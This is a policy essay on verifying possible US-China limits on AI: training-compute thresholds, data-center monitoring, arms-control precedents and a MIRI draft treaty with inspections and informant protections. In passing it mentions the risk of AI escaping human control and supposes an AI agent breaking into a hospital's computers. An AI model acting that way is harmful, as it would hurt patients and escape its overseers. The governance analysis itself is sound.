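Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations because the parties consider models trained on that scale dangerous. Better training methods then cut the computing needed to reach the same capabilities by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers can build a model with the capabilities that worried the negotiators using only 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is about a ninth of the limit.

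The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. After two years, the run would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations if efficiency doubled each year, but 10<sup>24</sup> if it improved tenfold a year. Negotiators who wanted a limit to last five years would have to guess the rate in advance.

Greater efficiency also makes the run easier to hide, because a smaller site can finish it in a reasonable time. The table below uses the threefold rate and assumes, as in the earlier examples, that chips work at a third of their full speed. It leaves out improvements in the chips themselves.

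| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations today | Same result after two years | Same result after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81,000 (Huawei's Horinger site) | 22 days | 2.4 days | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 175 days | 19 days | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 4.8 years | 195 days | 22 days |

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is well below the size outsiders can usually find. Today it would take almost five years to complete the forbidden run, so inspectors could reasonably ignore it, but four years from now it would take about three weeks.

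The parties could keep lowering the limit to match. At the threefold rate, it would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after four years. The agreement would then cover many more companies, as well as smaller buildings, which satellites miss. A fixed limit would remain easier to check, but it would gradually stop preventing what it was meant to prevent.

SALT had a milder version of this problem with the Soviet SS-19, because the United States could observe the new missile's flight tests. Developers can improve a training method without doing anything as visible as a flight test.

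Training may also become a poorer guide to what models can do. Daley notes that some models gain new capabilities without another training run, by doing more computing when they answer a question. He still considers training defensible to monitor for now, since a very large run needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before anyone uses the model. But he regards training as a warning sign, one that governments would have to keep revising. A ceiling on data-center capacity would cover computing for both training and answers, although the same number of megawatts would still provide more capability each year.

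### Limits that need access or special hardware

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly thinks that a state on its own can use satellites and intelligence to see the "broad shape" of another country's investment in computing and power, but that these methods are of limited use for checking rules about what the computers do. Its report rates several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort.

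| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

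The agreements that states could verify today involve giving something away or working together. States could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, which include limits on training runs. Under the Oxford plan for changing this, companies would install special verification hardware in their data centers, and the states would set up a separate data center that both had checked, where they could test claims without handing over the underlying secrets.

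At the rate of improvement assumed above, a training run that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start would need only about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> five years later, when the hardware was ready. The plan allows for this by assuming that progress is rapid and that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. The rules would therefore have to cover small data centers as well as large ones, which makes the cooperation of their owners even more important.

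Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself, so that the system could still work if one failed. They based the proposal on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
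| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs new sensors and probably separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Few or loyal accomplices may stay silent |
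| Interviews | Questioning exposes inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The sensor layer works like an audit. Suppose a data center's power meters imply that its chips did 100 units of computing in a month, but the owner declares jobs that add up to only 70. The owner has to explain the other 30. To catch an owner who exaggerates the size of the declared jobs, inspectors could also repeat part of the work on computers they trust and compare the results. A foreign government that has only overhead photographs of the data center can't do any of these checks.

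Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and only the last might work without the other side's permission. They treat satellite images and public records as less robust supplements, not as a layer. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that a model came from the computing its developer declared, checking that it passes the required tests, accounting for all work at known data centers, and making sure there are no hidden data centers. National technical means would contribute mainly to the last task, and only if the hidden site was large.

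The layers that use chips, taps and sensors also need more research before they could withstand a determined government. Even a perfect system would prove only that someone had followed a technical rule, such as keeping a run below a set number of operations. As the efficiency example shows, following the rule might not make anyone safer.

### Why a government might refuse access

Countries can let inspectors in when outside observation isn't enough, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that arms control usually breaks down at this step. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it threatens the country's security. For many weapons, no arrangement meets both conditions.

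Negotiations over anti-satellite weapons ran into this difficulty because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a proposed ban. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the Americans insisted that they would not use the Shuttle as a weapon but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check.

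Inspections might have helped, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed in inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" to American security. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without an agreement. Poor relations may partly explain this failure, though the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect missiles under the INF Treaty of 1987.

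States have accepted inspectors in nuclear plants, which can also serve civilian and military purposes. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the plants' isolation. An inspector who sees everything in a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they had nuclear secrets in mind.

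A large data center is much less isolated. Daley warns that someone monitoring a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites are used for national-security work. Even a series of brief reports confirming compliance might reveal how often a company runs experiments. Better AI would let the other side learn more from the same reports, including old ones it had stored.

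Daley's remedy is "filterability". Monitoring equipment would release the answer to the compliance question and as little else as possible, and the inspected country could verify what the equipment had collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

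National technical means offer a limited view, but they let a government check an agreement without the other side having to open its most sensitive buildings. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognize a battleship from its guns and armor. An AI agreement that limited only large buildings could work similarly, but it could not control what happened inside them.

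### What each side can see of the other

Chinese analysts can learn more from American public documents than Americans can learn from Chinese ones. The Soviet Union had a similar advantage, but Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets would never admit that a treaty provided for verification by reading *Time* magazine.

Soviet officials may have been protecting their pride or keeping an argument in reserve, but there is also good reason not to rely on what the other side publishes, since its government may stop publishing or the documents may be wrong. A Chinese analyst who trusted xAI's permit application in Memphis would have missed more than half the gas turbines there. China would have even more reason for caution about a secret American government data center, which might have no informative public permit.

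The United States has a better view than China of where Nvidia's chips go, but not of where Chinese-made chips go. Some public Chinese documents also help show who is using American chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty tenders, which found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. Their account of the review also comes from the part of the article that an AI model largely wrote, so it deserves less weight than the Reuters report would. Like American permits, these documents would be a poor basis for an agreement, because the organizations could stop publishing them.

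A Chinese company might train a model on rented chips in a third country without importing any of them. Both governments could photograph the building, but the images wouldn't show who was renting the machines. If an American cloud company owned the chips, Washington might be able to demand its customer records, while Beijing would have to ask the host country or the customer. The reverse would be true of a Chinese cloud company.

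The agreement would also have to say whether the rented chips counted toward the limit of the owner, the customer or the country where the building stood. Without a rule, both governments could leave the same chips out of their declarations without hiding anything. As with the SS-19, better intelligence could not fill this gap in the agreement. Daley therefore argues that a real agreement would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services, even if only the United States and China had negotiated it.

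The United States may be better placed than China to check the other side's released models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published models that anyone can download and test in private. Many leading American models are available only through their developers' services, where the company can refuse customers or notice unusual tests. Neither country can use such tests to check what a developer has not released.

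Dodge and Hochberg think any agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. They expect American courts and agencies to enforce it against American companies, and the Chinese Communist Party to ignore it at home. They also argue that China favors regulation because it is behind and wants to slow the United States. They say better monitoring wouldn't solve the problem, because democracies have often detected violations and then done nothing. Their main example is Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty.

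The concern about unequal enforcement is serious, especially for limits on methods and uses, where the United States would have little chance of catching a violation. But the claim that computing and electricity are unsuited to ceilings goes too far, because outsiders have measured the capacity of large data centers accurately enough to be useful, and a government could keep that capacity below an agreed number.

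They recommend restricting China's access to chips, which also depends on knowing where chips go, and they admit that some chips get past current export controls. If the American government couldn't track chips well enough for a treaty, it would have some of the same trouble enforcing a ban, though export controls can slow China down without an accurate count of every chip there.

Buchheim thought an agreement with the Soviets had to "look bilateral" as well as be good. In an AI agreement, equal inspection rights would look fair, but the United States might learn more from them than China would. China could reasonably ask for something in return, as the Soviet Union did when it treated secrecy as a national asset. If the agreement relied on national technical means alone, the rules would be formally equal, and China would keep its advantage from American openness without having to acknowledge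 it.

### How much doubt would governments accept?

Neither side could remove all doubt about the other's compliance, so each would have to decide how much to tolerate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some suspicious sites. According to Daley, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

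Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Each government could estimate the risk of missing a secret test, but could not calculate whether that risk was worth taking. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections a year would give a 6 percent chance of visiting the right site, and seven would give 14 percent. A country that cheated once a year would have about a 73 percent chance of escaping detection for five years with three annual inspections, and about 47 percent with seven. Inspectors would really have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so their chances would have been better.

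Technical arguments still mattered, and politicians could use them selectively. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens the tremor, which could make a test harder to detect. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well this might work under favorable conditions. Supporters stressed the difficulty of digging such a cavity and the consequences of being caught. Both arguments had a scientific basis, and neither side could prove that the other was asking for the wrong level of certainty.

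Negotiators of a limit on training runs would face similar choices. They would have to decide how large a hidden run the verification system must detect, how reliably, and how soon. They would also have to agree on how to count a run spread across several sites and how to tell when better training methods had made the limit obsolete. Opponents of the agreement could describe another way to cheat and ask for more access. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions increase doubt, and the doubt leads to demands for still more intrusive inspections.

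He suggests that scientists from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments settle on firm positions. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That pace would be far too slow for AI, so he recommends short rounds of testing that the participants could keep revising. Such tests could measure how much a method detects and what secrets it leaks, but a president would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

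The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests, which needed intrusive inspections, out of their 1963 test ban treaty, so both could go on testing underground. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by limiting the size of data centers and leaving out research methods and secret models. Each side could then check much of the agreement from outside, but both could keep developing more capable models in the permitted data centers.

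## How could secret evidence be used in an AI commission?

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

By late November 2026 the United States and China had announced no limit on AI that satellites could check, but they had begun to arrange regular talks. At earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tended to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

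On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, but left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day but used the term "AI" throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference hardly matters for talks, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But an agreement that set limits would need a single definition, as the dispute over "heavy" missiles showed.

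Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent then said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control". On November 20 Trump announced that the two countries would also set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them.

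Neither government has announced any means of verification. They have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They also have not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

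Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. As with the information that parties could volunteer in the SCC, the sender decides what to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notified the other. He expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

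The channel could also carry independent evidence, though not from satellites. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese investigators would have the hospital's records of the attack. If the victim's government could ask for an explanation, and the developer's government could send a warning, the channel would do part of the SCC's job. The governments would have to agree to answer each other's requests, but they would not need to limit AI development first.

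### Showing evidence to the suspect or to a third party

The US and the Soviet Union were the only members of the SCC, so any evidence the Americans showed there went straight to the Soviets. If an international body has its own staff, a government can give them its evidence, and they can then question the suspected state in their own name.

The IAEA has received evidence in this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions that member states gave the agency satellite images and documents about undeclared uranium enrichment in Iran, and that the agency required a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence. The agency's standard safeguards agreement obliges it to protect confidential information, and its staff face criminal penalties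 for leaks. These rules partly protect both the government that supplies the evidence and the one being inspected.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days. Any member may also request a "challenge inspection" of any place under another member's control, but only to resolve a question about possible non-compliance. This restriction guards against abuse in much the same way as the American practice in the SCC, where a question had to concern the treaty.

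Giving evidence to a third party protects the source better, but the suspected government cannot properly answer evidence it hasn't seen. The staff may also be unable to tell where the evidence came from or whether someone has altered it, so a rival could use a forged document to get inspectors into a sensitive building. The staff could reduce this risk by refusing to act on a secret report until they had confirmed part of it themselves, for example by buying a commercial satellite image of the site.

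### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that advanced AI might escape human control, wrote their draft agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

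The draft takes its rules on national technical means from the ABM Treaty, including the promises not to interfere with them or use deliberate concealment. As in the SCC, a party can raise "ambiguous situations", but the draft allows much more to happen after one is raised.

| Step in the draft | Evidence needed | Limits on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a concern | No stated minimum | Acknowledgment within 36 hours and an explanation within 5 days |
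| Challenge inspection | "Credible information" | Consensus of the Executive Council; access within 24 hours; at most 20 a year in one country |
| "Protective action" | "Credible evidence" | Normally a last resort; public statement; review by the council |

Both the government requesting an inspection and the one receiving it would have to approve the inspectors. The inspectors could tell the council only what was relevant to the agreement. While the inspectors waited for access, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These rules would protect both sides, and the annual limit on inspections would stop a government from using them to harass a rival.

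The limit also makes intelligence more important. If a country had 500 large data centers and one was being used to break the rules, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have only a 4 percent chance of visiting that one. The council would need good outside evidence to choose which sites to inspect.

The requirement for consensus could prevent inspections in the cases that matter most. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. If consensus has its ordinary meaning, each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to run their own verification efforts too, but an American agency could not enter a Chinese data center on its own authority.

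Another provision would put intelligence sources at risk. The coalition's technical body would have to pass all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Suppose Japan gave this body a report from an informant in a secret Chinese data center. Taken literally, the rule would require the body to send the report to Beijing. Yet the draft also requires the body to protect state secrets and informants' identities, and its commentary cites the intelligence agencies' practice of never passing on shared information without the originator's permission. Negotiators would have to decide which rule took priority, and until then few agencies would supply their best evidence.

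A cluster at the limit of 16 H100-equivalents is also far too small to observe from above, since it would use only 24 kilowatts at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Scher and colleagues accept that national technical means would miss some dangerous violations, so they rely heavily on informants. Their draft would prohibit governments from punishing anyone, including a public official, who in good faith gave another party credible information about a violation. It would also require the parties to offer these people and their families asylum.

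A Chinese official would have a legal right to tell Washington about a secret data center, and an American official would have the same right to tell Beijing about one in Nevada. Neither government is likely to accept this for its military sites. The researchers themselves worry that offering informants money might look like paying citizens to defect.

Protective actions, which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, are the most dangerous part of the draft. A government that took one would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but not its evidence. It could therefore bomb a data center on the basis of a secret report, and the council would review the evidence only afterward, if the government agreed to show it. The threat of such actions addresses the complaint that democracies often detect violations and then do nothing,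 but a mistake would do far more harm than any false alarm in the SCC.

Scher and colleagues would introduce the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The 2026 dialogue fits that first stage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit's results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

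### What a charter could say

A more modest commission could adopt only some of these rules. Covering ambiguous situations, as the SCC did, is the easiest to defend, because most outside evidence about data centers concerns buildings whose contents no outsider has seen.

The main objection is that a rival could use such questions to gather intelligence. To prevent this, a charter could require the asking government to name a place, describe what it had observed there, and identify the rule that might apply. A question about an unreported building with the cooling capacity of a large data center would meet these requirements, but a request to explain a company's recent hiring would not, unless the agreement restricted research.

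A ban on interference could keep the ABM Treaty's wording, because jamming a satellite is much the same act whatever the satellite is photographing. The ban on concealment would be harder to adapt. The ABM Treaty made an exception for current construction practices, but the corresponding clause in the MIRI draft does not. Many data centers already have indoor substations, buried cables or hidden cooling equipment, so a strict reading of that clause could make ordinary buildings violations. Keeping the exception, however, would let owners copy whichever existing design revealed the least.

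SALT II's rule on silo shelters suggests a solution, since it depended on a shelter's effect and not its purpose. The parties could agree that any new data center above a certain size must either leave its cooling equipment visible or report its cooling capacity. An owner could enclose the fans to reduce noise, or pipe waste heat to nearby homes, after reporting the capacity. The same rule should cover false equipment, since an owner might install idle fans to make a site appear to house chips that were really somewhere else.

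Such a rule would still depend on honest reporting for indoor equipment. But the other side could raise a question based solely on an unreported roof over a row of chillers, without having to prove why the owner had built it.

Public imagery could often replace a secret source. In the 1970s the Americans could not show the Soviets a satellite photograph without revealing something about the camera. Today a government that learns of a data center from an informant can buy a commercial image detailed enough to count the fans, then attach the image to its question. The other side can buy an image of the same place from another company to check that the first is genuine. Allies and journalists could see the first image too, if the governments agreed to publish it.

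This does not hide the source completely. Officials who receive a photograph of a remote valley may ask why anyone was looking there and start searching for an informant. An agency could make its choice of location less obvious by regularly photographing whole regions. Governments could also order the commercial companies they regulate to stop selling images of certain places.

The government asking the question also faces a subtler risk of misleading itself. If an informant invents a secret AI project and gives the location of a real factory, a photograph will show a large building there. Analysts may count the photograph as independent evidence, although they only looked at that building because of the informant. The photograph supports the story only if it shows something a factory would not have, such as unusually powerful cooling.

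Finally, a charter could let a government choose whether to ask a question, show its evidence or request a visit. Showing evidence reveals more about a government's sources than asking a question does, and a government that requests a visit risks its reputation if the inspectors find nothing. A government should therefore usually begin with a question, but the charter should not require it to take every step in order. If satellites showed trucks removing equipment from a suspect building, waiting for a written explanation could make a visit too late to be useful.

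### An unreported 300 MW site

In this hypothetical case, Countries A and B have agreed to report every data center with more than 100 MW of IT power, and the number of chips in each. Country A's satellites find a building in Country B that is not on the list. Its cooling equipment implies about 300 MW of IT power, and it has far more cooling for its floor area than an ordinary data center needs. Country A's count of the chips in Country B is also short by about 200,000 H100-equivalents, give or take 100,000.

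Allowing for the usual error of a factor of 1.4, the site's IT power would be between about 214 and 420 MW. Even the lower figure is more than twice the reporting threshold.

The 300 MW estimate and the 200,000 missing chips support the same conclusion, but the match is weaker than it looks. At the rates of power use given earlier, 300 MW could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were H100s, 350,000 if they were GB200s, and 140,000 if they were Huawei's Ascend chips. Given the error in the power estimate, almost any shortfall between 100,000 and 490,000 would have seemed to match.

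Country A asks what the building is for and whether Country B considers it covered by the reporting rule. It attaches a commercial photograph and the coordinates, but does not mention the missing chips, because part of its count comes from an informant at a chip distributor whom it wants to protect. Withholding the count also lets Country A test the answer. This puts Country B at little disadvantage, because it knows exactly which building the question is about. In 1985, the Soviets did not know exactly which of their tests the Americans found suspicious, because the Americans withheld the dates.

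Suppose Country A's analysts think there is a 40 percent chance that Country B is deliberately hiding an AI data center, a 20 percent chance that it simply failed to report an ordinary one, and a 40 percent chance that the building has another use. The chance that the building is an AI data center is then 60 percent, about the same as with two independent clues in the earlier false-alarm example. The middle columns of the table show how likely each reply would be in each situation, and these numbers are also guesses.

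| Country B's reply | If it hid the site | If it failed to report it | If the site has another use | Chance of a hidden AI site after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building has another use | 50% | 0% | 80% | 38% |
| Sorry, here is a late declaration | 20% | 90% | 0% | 31% |
| We refuse to discuss it | 30% | 10% | 20% | 55% |

For the first reply, the calculation is (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 38 percent. That is little changed from the original suspicion of 40 percent, because a guilty government would often give the same answer as an innocent one. Different guesses would give different figures, but a bare statement that is easy to make and hard to check should never change the level of suspicion much.

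Country B says the building is a cryptocurrency mine. Country A can now ask for details that it can check, such as who operates the mine and where the operator bought its machines. Suppose these checks would support 95 percent of true explanations but only 20 percent of false ones. The chance of a hidden AI site then falls to about 12 percent if the checks support Country B's explanation, and rises to about 91 percent if they don't. The details are therefore much more informative than the original reply.

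If the site turned out to be a genuine mine, Country A would still have 200,000 chips unaccounted for and would no longer know where to look for them. Analysts who had treated the site and the missing chips as one case might be tempted to stop investigating both.

Suppose Country B apologizes and belatedly declares 190,000 H100-equivalents at the site. Each would be using about 1.6 kilowatts, which is plausible for a building full of H100s, and the shortfall would drop to 10,000, well within the margin of error. If Country B had declared only 60,000, each would be using about 5 kilowatts, more than twice as much as the Ascend chips. Even at the low end of the power estimate, each would be using about 3.6 kilowatts. Country A could challenge that number using only the photograph, without revealing what its informant had said.

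Even if a government declares a believable number of chips, the commission still wouldn't know what they had done before anyone asked. If 190,000 H100-equivalents ran at a third of their full speed, as in the earlier examples, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over nine days, or about nineteen such runs in six months. The commission should also be wary of accepting late declarations without consequences, because a government could then hide every site and report only those the other side discovered. One remedy would be to require a visit to any large site that its owner reported only after being asked about it.

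**Country B refuses.** It says that the building is a military site and that it will not discuss the matter. The chance of a hidden AI site rises to 55 percent, which is far from proof. An innocent government might also refuse, either to protect an unrelated secret or to avoid setting a precedent. Country A could now show more of its evidence to the two commissioners alone, then propose a limited visit. The MIRI draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive facilities, though Scher and colleagues concede that other governments might find this unfair.

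A second refusal would be more suspicious than the first if the visit was narrow enough to protect legitimate secrets. If Country A asked to copy everything on the computers, even an innocent government would say no, so a refusal would reveal almost nothing.

Inspectors need to visit a site when all the remaining explanations would look the same from outside. Another photograph of the fans might reduce the error in the power estimate, but Country A still could not tell an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine with similar cooling. It would then have to ask for access or accept the uncertainty. If it asked for access, it could still use its satellites to check that nobody moved equipment out before the inspectors arrived.

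A visit could settle some questions quickly. Inspectors could test a declaration of 190,000 chips by examining a random sample. If one chip in twenty were of a different type from the one declared, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). Inspectors could also read serial numbers and compare them with sales records without seeing any software.

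A visit would be much better for establishing which chips are present than for finding out what they had been doing, unless the agreement had already required the owner to keep tamper-resistant records. Moving tens of thousands of chips within the draft's 24-hour limit would take many trucks, which officials could stop and search, but the owner could delete the records of a training run in minutes.

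### How long could an answer take?

The SCC worked too slowly for a case like this. The Americans waited ten months before asking about the SA-5 radar, and the question about the new silos took four years to close.

If Country A took as long to ask its first question as the Americans did over the SA-5, the owner of the 300 MW site could complete more than thirty training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time.

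Scher and colleagues chose a five-day deadline because the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days seemed too long for AI, and they think even five might be too long. They hope rulings will come fast enough that governments will wait for them before taking protective action. But most of the delay in the SA-5 case came before the Americans asked, so a deadline for the reply would not have shortened that part.

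Governments could save time at this stage by deciding some cases in advance. A president might authorize the commissioner to ask about any unreported building above 100 MW without seeking approval each time. The president would then have less control over when questions were asked, which could be awkward if one arrived during a summit. The commission could also keep permanent staff instead of meeting twice a year. Triolo expects the incident channel to need dedicated technical staff in any case.

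Raising questions quickly has its own risks. In 1975, doing so could have meant accusing the Soviet Union of a laser attack when the cause was burning gas. An honest government may also need more than five days to find out what a private company is doing in a remote building. If the other side is considering a military strike, it could mistake an ordinary bureaucratic delay for an admission of guilt.

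Asking earlier would often be safer than demanding faster answers. A 300 MW site takes many months to build, so Country A could have asked about it during construction, and Country B could have reported it before any chips arrived. A visit at that stage would also expose fewer secrets, because the halls would be empty. Asking early would not help if the owner moved chips into an existing building. It would also do little to enforce a limit on training runs, because a company with a large, properly reported data center can start a forbidden run without building anything.
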